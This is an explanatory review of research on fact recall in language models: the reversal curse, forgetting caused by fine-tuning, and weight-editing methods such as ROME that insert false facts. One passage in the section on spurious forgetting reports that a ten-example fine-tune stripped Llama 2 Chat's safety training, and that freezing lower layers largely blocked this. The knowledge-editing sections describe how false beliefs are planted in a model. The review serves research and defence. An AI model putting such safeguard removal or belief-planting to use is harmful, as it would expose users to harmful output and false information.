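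When the training text put the description before the name, the model gave the correct name for 96.7% of new prompts containing the description, but it gave the correct description for only 0.1% of prompts containing the name. When the name came first, the model produced the description from the name 50.0% of the time and never produced the correct name from the description. Exact matching is a harsh test for a long description, which helps explain the 50.0%, but not why the model never produced the correct name.

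Berglund and colleagues tested whether models could reverse facts they had been trained on. Across 12 training runs with four sizes of GPT-3, they found no significant difference between the probability of the right name and that of a random one. In 11 of the runs, the right name was slightly less likely on average. Training on other facts in both orders didn't help, and neither did a larger dataset. But the models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

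Berglund and colleagues suggest, only as a sketch, that the cause lies in how training adjusts the weights. When a model trains on "A is B", each update makes B more likely after A. This may add information about B to the hidden state for A, but the update doesn't reward the model for predicting A from B. In terms of keys and values, training changes the value that the model returns for A's key but need not change the value for B's key.

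They also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named a parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, in 79% of cases. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right at least once in ten attempts in only 33% of cases. This isn't a controlled test, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the order in which the training data gave the names, and GPT-4's fine-tuning may lead it to decline to discuss private people. Llama models without fine-tuning showed the same imbalance.

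### Explaining and reducing the reversal curse

Early work on the reversal curse changed how models are trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, reached about 80% accuracy on a reversal task, compared with 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved reversal by training models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. They argue that even training on the whole internet wouldn't remove the problem, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order.

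Lampinen and colleagues repeated the celebrity experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. After fine-tuning, the model scored close to zero on reversed questions. It answered almost all of them correctly when the whole training set was in the prompt instead. Fine-tuning worked about as well when the training data included reversals and inferences written by a model.

The test compared the right name with three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%. The fine-tuned model did much worse because training had biased it toward names that followed a description, whatever the question was. Its near-zero accuracy therefore partly reflects this bias, as well as a missing link between the description and the right name.

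The curse was also weaker when a fact belonged to a larger body of knowledge. On the nonsense categories, models scored above chance on reversals after fine-tuning alone. A model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings may infer that an eagle is a kind of bird without having stored that statement directly.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, show that ordinary transformers can learn to reverse facts. They gave each person a single symbol with its own vector and trained the models on many facts in both directions and others in only one. For the missing directions, the models reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means that the right answer always ranked first. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the snapshot that did best on the test.

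Real names consist of several tokens, and Wang and Sun see two resulting problems. A model reads a name in its lower layers but prepares to write one in its upper layers, and it may never connect the two representations. Also, learning about one person changes the representation of others. Suppose a and b are the vectors for two people, and α and β are the activations in the feed-forward block that produce them. One training step then changes a by

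Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

where L is the prediction error and η the step size. The first term is the change that reduces the error for a. The second is the change meant for b, which affects a in proportion to the overlap between α and β. People with similar names are likely to have overlapping activations, so this is a form of interference. In a redesigned model that predicts whole entities instead of words, reversal worked, but it got worse as more people shared a first or last name.

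*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that a model with 1 billion weights reached 50% success on reversal tasks after training on modified data that contained no reversed facts. The model can still learn a shortcut that limits its success. *Latent learning* (2025) suggests leaving the weights unchanged and retrieving the relevant training text into the prompt, where models can use it more flexibly.

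### Anya's biography under different conditions

The table applies these results to Anya. The last column assumes a model that is good at using text in its prompt.

| Prompt | Trained on one biography | Trained on five varied biographies | Biography in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her biography up to "She had a professional role at" | Right | Right | Right |
| When was she born? | Right about a third of the time | Usually right | Right |
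| Which company did she work for? | Usually wrong | Usually right | Right |
| Who was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, and worked for Meta Platforms? | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The entries for the reverse question after training are based on a companion study by Allen-Zhu and Li. According to Berglund and colleagues, the study found that models failed completely at the reverse question, even after training on varied biographies. Rewording and reordering help a model connect a name to the description that follows it, but they don't help it recall the name from the description if the name always comes first. The model would need some training text that gives the description first.

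### From templates to the web

Web training data is very different from the invented biographies. It includes questions and answers, several accounts of most well-known people, and many sentences that give a description before a name. Any of these could prevent the failures seen with one biography per person. The celebrity effect suggests that the way a model learned about other people may also help it recall facts about someone with a single web page. The 9.7% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often a large model fails on facts that appeared in only one form in its training data.

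Templates probably don't cause the effect by themselves, because biographies that Llama wrote in free prose gave similar results. But apart from the place of work, which follows from the employer, the invented attributes are independent of one another, so a model can't infer Anya's birthplace from the other facts about her. Real facts are connected, and the experiments with nonsense categories suggest that these connections give a model other ways to reach an answer. Experiments on small models trained on one kind of text also can't show how much reasoning would help.

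The experiments are better evidence of why recall fails than of how often it fails. They show that repeating a fact in the same words can't replace stating it in varied ways, and that the direction in which a fact is stated matters even when the wording varies. Both effects should be strongest for a large model's rare facts. This is consistent with frontier models' lower recall of rare facts and with GPT-5's small disadvantage on reverse questions.

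### Reciting a fact without being able to use it

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models of up to 8 billion weights on real but obscure facts from biomedical and academic databases. Before fine-tuning, the models got at most 6% of these facts right. Each training question covered a single fact, for example that the protein expressed in the embryo is IGFBP3, or that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The researchers then asked questions that combined two facts, such as which drug targets the protein expressed in the embryo.

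The six models recalled at least 97% of the single facts but answered only 5% to 18% of these two-step questions correctly. Larger models had the same problem. The models did much better on questions that asked for an answer shared by two learned facts, getting 77% to 98% right, because they had already learned to give that answer to each half of the question.

Dai and colleagues used a test called self-patching to find out whether the facts were available inside the model. They ran the two-step question once and saved the hidden state for the first subject ("embryo") at one layer, then ran the question again with that state inserted at another layer. Because this supplies no outside information, if the answer becomes right, the model already held something useful, but at the wrong depth. They tried every pair of layers, and with the best pair, accuracy on the biomedical two-step questions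 rose from an average of 12.1% to 44.4%.

Most of the successful patches moved a state from an early or late layer into a middle layer. Dai and colleagues infer that fine-tuning stores a new fact where the model can recite it, but not in the middle layers, where multi-step reasoning happens. This makes sense for the late layers, because the model may identify IGFBP3 too late to look up anything about it. Fine-tuning rarely corrects the problem, because once the model can recite a fact, the remaining error is too small to drive further change.

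Searching for the best pair of layers gives the model hundreds of chances to answer each question correctly, so some of the gain may be luck. A stronger test used only two fixed pairs per model, one from about 10% of the way through the network to the midpoint and the other from about 80% back to the midpoint. The table shows the percentage of biomedical two-step questions answered correctly with each method.

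| Model | No help | Told to reason step by step | Patch from an unrelated fact | Two fixed patches | Best patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 34.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 43.5 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4 | 39.0 | 19.4 | 40.9 | 50.4 |

Dai and colleagues say that the fixed patches recover 58% to 75% of the improvement from the best patch, but the paper's detailed results imply 70% to 77%. Accuracy itself rose only to 35.7% with the fixed patches, averaged over all six models. On two-step questions, the recovered share is 75% for all three Qwen models and 70% for all three Llama models. These figures are surprisingly uniform for separate tests, so the result needs replication.

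The experiment supports access failure for some of the facts, because moving a state within the network wouldn't produce the right drug so often if the weights didn't hold the information. But even the best patch left more than half of the two-step questions unanswered. In the 7-billion-weight model, an instruction to reason step by step worked almost as well as the fixed patches, probably because the model writes the intermediate answer into the text and can then process it from the first layer. However, the same instruction cut that model's accuracy on the easier questions about shared answers from 77.4% to 39.8%.

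## What fine-tuning does to facts already learned

Dai and colleagues studied what a model can do with facts it has just learned through fine-tuning. Researchers largely agree that the same training can also damage facts the model already had, even if the new text doesn't contradict them. It is harder to tell whether training has overwritten the old facts or the model still holds them and fails to recall them.

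### Learning new facts at the cost of old ones

To measure the damage, researchers first have to establish what a model knew. A common method comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024). Researchers ask the model about each fact many times, putting different example questions before it each time. A fact is "highly known" if the model's top answer is always right, "maybe known" if it is only sometimes right, "weakly known" if the right answer appears only when the model samples less likely answers, and "unknown" if it never appears. The study found that as models learned unknown facts, they made more errors on facts they had known.

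In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with three open models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Their main training set contained 8,000 unknown facts and 8,000 highly known ones, which teach the question format without adding information. They tested the models on highly known facts that were not in the training set.

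In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes through the data, while the model was learning the format. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. The new facts caused this drop, rather than fine-tuning in general, because accuracy stayed at about 95% when the researchers left those facts out. In the two larger models, training with the new facts left accuracy 11 to 12 points lower than training without them.

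### Facts the model only half knows

Accuracy fell more on less secure facts. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, it dropped 21 points on maybe-known facts, from about 64% to 43%, and 13 points on highly known facts measured from the same starting point.

For weakly known facts, however, the model got about 15% to 17% right before fine-tuning, about 14% after training on the full mixture, and only 4% to 5% after training on highly known facts alone. Leaving out new facts therefore protects what a model knows well, but not necessarily what it barely knows. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training only on highly known facts may tune the model to a kind of recall that works for easy facts and fails for harder ones. The model seems more likely to have lost access to the weakly known facts than to have overwritten them, because this training included no new facts.

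Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found a similar pattern in Llama models. They sorted facts by how often the pretrained model completed them correctly, then trained on 1,920 examples from one group at a time. Llama 3 8B answered 93.2% of the best-known test facts correctly after training on other well-known facts, and 83.5% after training on facts it had never got right. But it answered only 24.3% of the barely known test facts correctly after training on well-known facts, compared with 40.1% after training on barely known ones. Training on facts the model had completed correctly between a quarter and half of the time gave the best overall result.

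The models did best after training on just 240 examples, whichever group of facts was used. When the facts were ones Llama 3 8B had never got right, increasing the number of examples from 240 to 1,920 lowered its average accuracy by 8.9 points.

### What protects the old facts

Kaplan and colleagues' main remedy is self-distillation. They train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format, and keep a frozen copy, called the teacher. They then continue training on known and unknown facts together, minimizing

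L = L_task + λ L_distill

where L_task is the usual prediction error. L_distill measures how far the model's probabilities for each next token have moved from the teacher's, and λ sets how much this counts. The method compares the two models only on the new training data, so it needs none of the original pretraining text. The table shows how it performed in the 1.5-billion-weight model.

| Training method | New facts recalled (%) | Held-out old facts recalled (%) |
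|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Penalty on moving away from earlier weights | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| LoRA, better of two sizes | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Attention weights only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Standard, without the new facts | not applicable | 95.8 |

Self-distillation removed most of the damage and lowered the score on new facts by about one point. Training only the attention weights protected the old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, which is useful if a developer only wants to change the style or format of the answers. According to one of the paper's appendices, training all the attention weights isn't enough to protect old facts, but the results it refers to show the opposite, so self-distillation is the better-supported remedy.

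In the LoRA experiment, the model lost about ten points from its peak even though its original weights didn't change and so still held every old fact. Removing the added matrices would restore every old answer, but the model would also lose everything it had just learned.

Ordinary fine-tuning data does less damage to old facts than a list of 8,000 unfamiliar facts. Kaplan and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. After standard fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on old facts was only 2.6 points below its starting level, though 7.4 points below the best level reached in any of the runs. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 3.1 points above the starting level. In a test of 200 instructions, the two methods produced responses of about the same quality.

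### Why similar names do the damage

Kaplan and colleagues considered three reasons why new facts might harm old ones. Fine-tuning rewards an answer to every question, so a model may learn to guess. The model might also run out of capacity, with new facts displacing old ones. Or the new facts may interfere with old ones because the model represents their subjects in similar ways.

To compare these, they taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Learning a million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning places with random identifiers never lowered it by more than about 4 points, even with a million of them. If capacity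 were the problem, both kinds should have done similar harm.

The researchers also made names that were partly identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar each kind of name was, in the model's last layer, to the names of real cities. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts with each kind of name.

| Form of the new names | Average similarity to real cities | Loss on old facts (points) |
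|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The memory of keys and values accounts for this order. When the model learns that a new subject j has the answer a, one training step changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

change = η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × (k_j · k_h)

Here η is the step size, u_y and u_a are the output vectors for the two answers, and ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan because the keys for Bergadena and Milan overlap.

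The formula predicts the order of the results better than their size. According to Kaplan and colleagues, the total disturbance grows with the square root of the number of new facts, multiplied by their typical overlap. With the similarities in the table, a million identifiers should disturb the old facts about six times as much as 10,000 name-like places, but they did less harm. The measured similarity probably overstates the overlap that matters, since hidden states for unrelated words also tend to resemble each other. Kaplan and colleagues claim only to predict the order.

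The guessing habit is also harder to rule out than they suggest. A model can easily distinguish an identifier from a name, so it might learn to guess only about identifiers, and names that are partly identifiers might give partial protection for the same reason. But the hidden states offer separate evidence for interference, since a habit of guessing wouldn't need to change how the model represents real places such as Milan. As the model learned name-like places, its hidden states for real places, measured at the end of the name in a middle layer, drifted by about 11%. They drifted by about 5% when it learned identifiers, or when it learned name-like places with self-distillation.

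### A new fact in unrelated answers

Interference can also spread a new answer to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on one odd text at a time, mixed into ordinary training for 20 to 40 steps. In one text, people associate joy with the color vermilion. After training on this text, the model completed a sentence about the color of polluted water with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also used the word for sand and human skin.

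The researchers call this priming, and score it by the average of

P_after(keyword) / P_before(keyword)

over sentence openings on the same theme, such as other questions about colors. They tested 1,320 texts built around 12 keywords on models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword in the new text before training. If this was below about one in a thousand, so that the word came as a surprise, the word spread to other answers. Above that level it hardly spread at all.

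A ratio like this can exaggerate small changes, because a very rare word may become a hundred times more likely and still be rare. But the pattern also held among texts that shared a keyword, so the word's rarity can't explain it. The models also used the keyword more often in the text they generated. Priming was much weaker when the sentence opening had a different theme, such as countries instead of colors, which fits the idea that interference depends on how similar the contexts are.

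### Forgetting that training can reverse

A drop in accuracy doesn't show whether a model has lost a fact or just fails to recall it. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of the losses they measured may be failures of recall, but they did not test for this. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) did test for it in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of this last stage.

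For the recovery test, the researchers took a copy of the model from some point in the last stage, gave it one pass of training on questions about half of the people from earlier training, and tested it on the other half. This training can't supply the answers for the people in the test, so the model can only get them right if it still held those facts. Accuracy on the test people recovered to nearly 100% in a copy taken after the initial collapse, and to 96% in one taken at the end of the stage. Zheng and colleagues call this recoverable loss of accuracy spurious forgetting.

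This is strong evidence for access failure, but the facts were still hard to recover. The recovery test used questions about tens of thousands of the people the model had learned about before fine-tuning, a much larger intervention than rewording a prompt or letting a model reason before it answers. Without that intervention, a user of the fine-tuned model would have got wrong answers.

Zheng and colleagues think the early steps undo task alignment, their term for the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a given kind of question. The weight changes in those steps lay in nearly the same space as the changes made when the model first learned to answer questions about the old people. Later changes lay in a different space, especially in the lower layers. A simplified mathematical model of stacked layers also suggests that disturbances begin in the lower layers and accumulate through the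 higher ones.

The researchers therefore froze the lowest seven layers and stopped training once the model got 99% of the new questions right. Final accuracy on the people learned earlier rose from 11% to 44%, still far below the 96% reached in the recovery test. Keeping 20% of the old questions in the training data raised accuracy to 77%, and keeping half of them raised it to 81%.

Outside the invented biographies, the effect of freezing layers depended on the task. After Llama 2 7B Chat was fine-tuned on ten examples that taught it to obey every instruction, 99.8% of harmful requests got past its safety training. With the lowest six layers frozen, about 1% did. Freezing helped much less when a model had to learn new facts, and it could lower accuracy. In Pythia-410M, which learned ten batches of new concepts in turn, freezing two layers after the first batch raised average accuracy from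 36.0% to 42.2%, but freezing six lowered it to 30.3%.

### Collapse, recovery and erosion

The recovery test shows that old facts can survive, but not what hides them. Palit and colleagues looked for the cause in a setting where some of the old facts come back without any training on old material. They divided the possible answers for each attribute, such as hometown or employer, into two halves, A and B. Half of the 4,000 people in the original training had answers from A and half had answers from B. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B.

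Recall of the old people with B answers declined only slowly. Recall of those with A answers collapsed before the model had learned most of the new facts, partly recovered while training continued on the new people alone, and then slowly declined. In an eight-layer transformer with attention but no feed-forward blocks, accuracy fell as low as 12%. With feed-forward blocks, it fell to 53%, returned to 93% and eventually declined to 75%. When the new people had answers from both halves, recall of all the old facts declined gradually.

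To explain this, the researchers built a very small memory in which the key for fact i is

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

The vector μ is the same for all facts, e_i is specific to one fact, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys share. In a biography, the shared part might come from the wording of the question, since questions about hometowns are all worded similarly. A first matrix turns the key into a hidden state h, normalization rescales it to a fixed length, and a second matrix turns the result into scores for the possible answers.

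Training on n new facts moves the hidden state of an old fact a at the rate

dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b

where δ_b is the error at the hidden state of new fact b. As in Kaplan and colleagues' formula, each new fact affects an old one in proportion to the overlap of their keys. The parts specific to different facts point in almost unrelated directions, so any two keys overlap by about α, and the sum reduces to

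dh_a/dt ≈ −α × (mean error over the new facts)

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move together. This movement is the common shift. It is large only if the errors of the new facts point in similar directions. Here they do, because every new answer is in the B half, where the model at first puts too little probability. When the new answers are in both halves, the errors mostly cancel.

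The shift also happens faster than the model learns individual facts. What the new facts have in common acts on every hidden state with weight α, whereas a single fact's error acts on its own hidden state with weight 1/n. Recall of the old facts therefore collapses before the model has learned most of the new ones.

### An illustration with made-up scores

In this invented example, an old question has four possible answers (A1, A2, B1 and B2), and A1 is correct.

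| Stage | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A1 |
| Training adds 4 to both B scores | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | B1 or B2 |
| Subtract the 4 again | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A1 |
| Shift still present, and drift lowers A1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | B1 or B2 |
| Subtract the 4 again | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A2 |

After the shift the model answers wrongly, but A1 is still higher than A2, so the information that distinguishes this fact from others is intact. Subtracting 4 from both B scores restores the answer. Once drift has pushed A1 below A2, that information is no longer intact, and the same subtraction gives another wrong answer. Someone who sees only the model's answers couldn't tell the second row from the fourth.

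### Why normalization reverses the shift

Because of normalization, a larger shift shrinks the part of the hidden state that is specific to each fact. Early in training, this also reduces the error on the new facts, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers, so training keeps increasing the shift. Once the model has learned the individual answers, the specific parts point to the right ones and the shift weakens them, so further training on the new facts reduces the shift. The hidden states for the old facts contain the same shift, so many of the old answers come back too.

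In the small memory, the length s of the shift changes at the rate

ds/dt = α √d × σ (σ γ_shared − s γ_own) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here σ is the length of the specific part and d is the number of dimensions. γ_shared measures how much the shift favours the right new answers over the model's current predictions, and γ_own measures the same for the specific parts. The shift can move probability from the A half to the B half but can't favour one answer over another within a half, so γ_shared soon drops to about zero. After that, the shift grows while the model's predictions for the new facts are confidently wrong, which makes γ_own negative, and shrinks once γ_own turns positive. Without normalization, the formula becomes ds/dt = α γ_shared, so nothing reverses the shift, and in the simulation the old facts never recovered.

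A test in the transformer supports this timing. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but it always came when the model recalled between 36% and 44% of the new facts. With 125 new people instead of 500, it came later, when the model recalled 89% of the new facts. The timing depends on the number of facts in the same way in the small memory.

Recovery is incomplete because each new fact also shifts the answers to individual old facts towards its own, in proportion to how much their specific parts overlap, and nothing reverses these shifts. When the small memory got an old fact from group A wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the closest key twice as often as the answer of a randomly chosen new fact.

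### Subtracting the shift from trained models

Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the transformer's scores as in the illustration. For each attribute, they averaged the change in scores across the old facts with A answers and subtracted that average from the scores for each of those facts. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow erosion. In the model with feed-forward blocks, accuracy at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%. The subtraction is the same for every person, so it adds no information about who worked where, and that information must have survived in the weights. Without the subtraction, the attention-only model recalled only 12% of these facts, but the right answer still ranked first within its own half for 86% of them.

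Preventing the collapse doesn't prevent lasting loss. When the researchers removed the shared part of every update in the small memory, recall of the old facts never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45%, compared with 51% in ordinary training. Replaying a few old facts raised the lowest accuracy from 17% to 50%, but the final accuracy only from 54% to 62%.

The collapse that Zheng and colleagues found may have a different cause. In invented biographies, the answers for new people usually come from the same lists as those for the old ones. If that was true here, the common shift should have been small and the decline slow. Palit and colleagues suggest only that the shift may be one form of the loss of task alignment.

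### Removing part of the update in a pretrained model

In a more realistic test, Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, which had learned its facts from ordinary text. They tracked 422 old facts, of which the model recalled 87%. They used two sets of new facts, with answers that didn't begin like any of the old ones. One set gave invented people arbitrary employers, cities and languages, and the other linked real but little-known products to their manufacturers.

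The old facts in this model come in many wordings, so the researchers had no single average to subtract. Instead, they removed the strongest direction from the total change to each weight matrix. This direction accounts for about 15% of the change, measured by squared size. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| New facts | Training step | Old facts | Old facts, direction removed | New facts | New facts, direction removed |
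|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. With invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed while the model still knew almost none of the new ones. It later recovered in part, but at step 400 was still less than half its original level. With real products, recall never recovered by itself. A product's name often hints at the kind of company that makes it, so the shared direction keeps helping the model predict the new facts, and training doesn't remove the shift.

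Removing part of an update takes the model partway back to its earlier weights, which could restore old facts even if training had erased them. To control for this, the researchers compared edited and ordinary models that recalled equal shares of the new product facts. When both recalled 21%, 34% and 66% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88%, 88% and 79% of the old ones, and the ordinary model recalled 81%, 73% and 72%. The edit therefore improved recall of old facts by 7 to 15 points, less than the 24 points at step 400 in the table. A single direction per matrix also can't easily carry hundreds of separate answers, which makes it more likely that the facts were hidden than that the edit put them back.

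This is the most direct evidence for interference in a model trained on real text, and it shows that interference can cause access failure. But it comes from one small model, with new answers chosen to be as separate as possible from the old ones. Fine-tuning data with more varied answers would produce a weaker shift, and more of the loss might then be permanent.

Two other methods discard the largest changes from training. Ye and colleagues restored the weights that had changed most to their original values. They could undo up to 90% of the updates without lowering accuracy, and in some cases accuracy rose by more than ten points. Sun and colleagues tested two techniques, one that skipped the largest updates and one that rewrote the new text so that its surprising word came less abruptly. These techniques reduced priming by 50% to 95%, and the model still learned the new text. Restoring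 original weights could bring back facts that training had erased, which Palit and colleagues' subtraction of a uniform shift could not do, so Ye and colleagues' result doesn't show that the facts were still stored after training. It does suggest that much of the harm comes from changes the model didn't need to learn the new material.

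## Editing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing is meant to replace one fact without the unneeded weight changes that seem to cause much of the damage in fine-tuning. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues developed in 2022, partly to test their account of how models store facts. In that account, a feed-forward block returns a stored value for each subject's key, so replacing a fact should only require changing the value for one key.

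### How ROME replaces a fact

Suppose someone wants GPT-2 XL to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME does this in four steps.

1. Choose a layer. Causal tracing shows where feed-forward blocks contribute most to the right answer. In GPT-2 XL the effect centers on layer 18, so ROME edits that layer for every fact.
2. Compute the key k\*. This is the vector that enters the block's second matrix W at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over short random texts in front of the name.
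3. Find the value v\*. An optimizer searches for a vector that makes the model continue "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris" when the block returns that vector. It also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as a tower. No weights change in this step.
4. Change W so that it returns v\* for k\*.

The last step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already uses, and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that W is the best overall fit to these pairs, in the sense of least squares. It then looks for a new matrix Ŵ that fits the old pairs as closely as possible while satisfying Ŵk\* = v\* exactly. The solution is

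Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C = KKᵀ. This matrix records how strongly each pair of numbers in the keys tends to vary together, without first subtracting the average key. Nobody has a list of all the keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, including ordinary words as well as names. Multiplying the formula by k\* confirms that it works: the fraction becomes v\* − Wk\*, which added to Wk\* gives v\*.

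Later methods keep this basic design. MEMIT can insert thousands of facts at once. Hase and colleagues explain that, for a single fact, it differs from ROME only in spreading the update over several layers. AlphaEdit adds a projection that removes any part of the update that would act on the keys of facts to be preserved. If Δ is the update and P the projection, then Pk = 0 for each such key k, so (W + ΔP)k = Wk and the block's output for that key stays the same. The directions that P leaves available form the null space. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) describe this space as only nearly orthogonal to existing knowledge, so the protection is approximate. They also find that later fine-tuning removes AlphaEdit's edits more easily than MEMIT's.

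### Where else the change goes

The edit also changes the block's output for other keys. For any key k, the formula gives

Ŵk − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first factor is the change intended for the Space Needle, and the second is a single number that gives the share of that change k receives.

In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, the share is the cosine of the angle between the two keys. A paraphrase whose key has a cosine of 0.8 with k\* gets 80% of the change, and one with a cosine of 0.3 gets 30%. An unrelated subject whose key has a cosine of 0.5 gets 50%.

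Whether an answer changes also depends on how far the old answer's score was above the new one's. In the invented example below, the old answer scores 4 points higher than "Paris" for every prompt, and the full edit raises the score of "Paris" by 10 points.

| Prompt | Cosine with k\* | Gain for "Paris" | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used for the edit | 1.0 | 10 | Paris, by 6 |
| Close paraphrase | 0.8 | 8 | Paris, by 4 |
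| Unrelated subject | 0.5 | 5 | Paris, by 1 |
| Distant paraphrase | 0.3 | 3 | Old answer, by 1 |

The edit fails to change the answer to a distant paraphrase, and it makes the model place an unrelated building in Paris. Changing the edit's strength can't fix both errors, because the full gain would have to exceed 13.3 points to change the answer to the paraphrase but stay below 8 to leave the answer about the unrelated building unchanged.

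The real C improves on this by discounting directions that many keys share. Suppose two keys have a cosine of 0.5 only because half of each key's squared length lies in one common direction. If the average squared size of keys is ten times as large in that direction as in the others, the share falls from 50% to about 9%. But the same discount also reduces the share for a paraphrase that resembles k\* only in the common direction.

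A GPT model reads from left to right, so the key at the end of a name depends only on the name and the text before it. Rewording the text after the name leaves the key unchanged, and the block still returns v\* in full. If the answer is then wrong, the error must arise in later steps, perhaps because v\* produces "Paris" only with the phrasing used in the search. Using another name for the tower or changing the text before it does change the key.

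By the same reasoning, a question about who designed the Space Needle can have exactly the same key as the edited prompt, in which case it gets the full change. ROME protects other facts about the subject only through the penalty in step 3, which covers a single short prompt.

Even a small share might matter. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, compare the change an edit makes along each direction of the hidden states with the normal variation in that direction:

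R = √n |c| / σ

Here c is the size of the change, and σ/√n is the typical size of the hidden states in that direction over n inputs. Models hardly use some directions, so σ is very small there and R can be very large. In their measurements, a single edit often pushed R above 1 in many directions, so the change was larger than the normal signal. But they don't assume that these directions carry meaning, so a large R alone doesn't show that an edit has damaged a fact.

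### Three scores for an edit

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. One of them moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Three scores measure the result:

- Efficacy is how often the new answer is more probable than the old one for the prompt used in the edit.
- Paraphrase success is the same measure for rewordings of that prompt, many of which begin with unrelated text.
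- Neighborhood success is how often the old answer remains more probable for similar subjects that the edit should leave alone, such as other institutions in Ankara.

The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL in percent. MEND is a method that trains a separate network to predict suitable weight changes.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase success | Neighborhood success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
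| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Each of the other methods misses paraphrases or changes the answers for similar subjects, and MEND does both. ROME largely avoids both problems. Its results depend on how the key is computed, as one would expect from the formula. When the researchers computed the key from the name alone, without random text in front, the harmonic mean of the three scores fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

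All three scores compare the probabilities of two answers and ignore every other answer. If an edited model gave Glasgow a probability of 5%, Ankara 2% and Istanbul 40%, the edit would count as effective even though the model would write "Istanbul". Another weakness, shown in the first row, is that GPT-2 XL already preferred the false answer 22.2% of the time before any edit.

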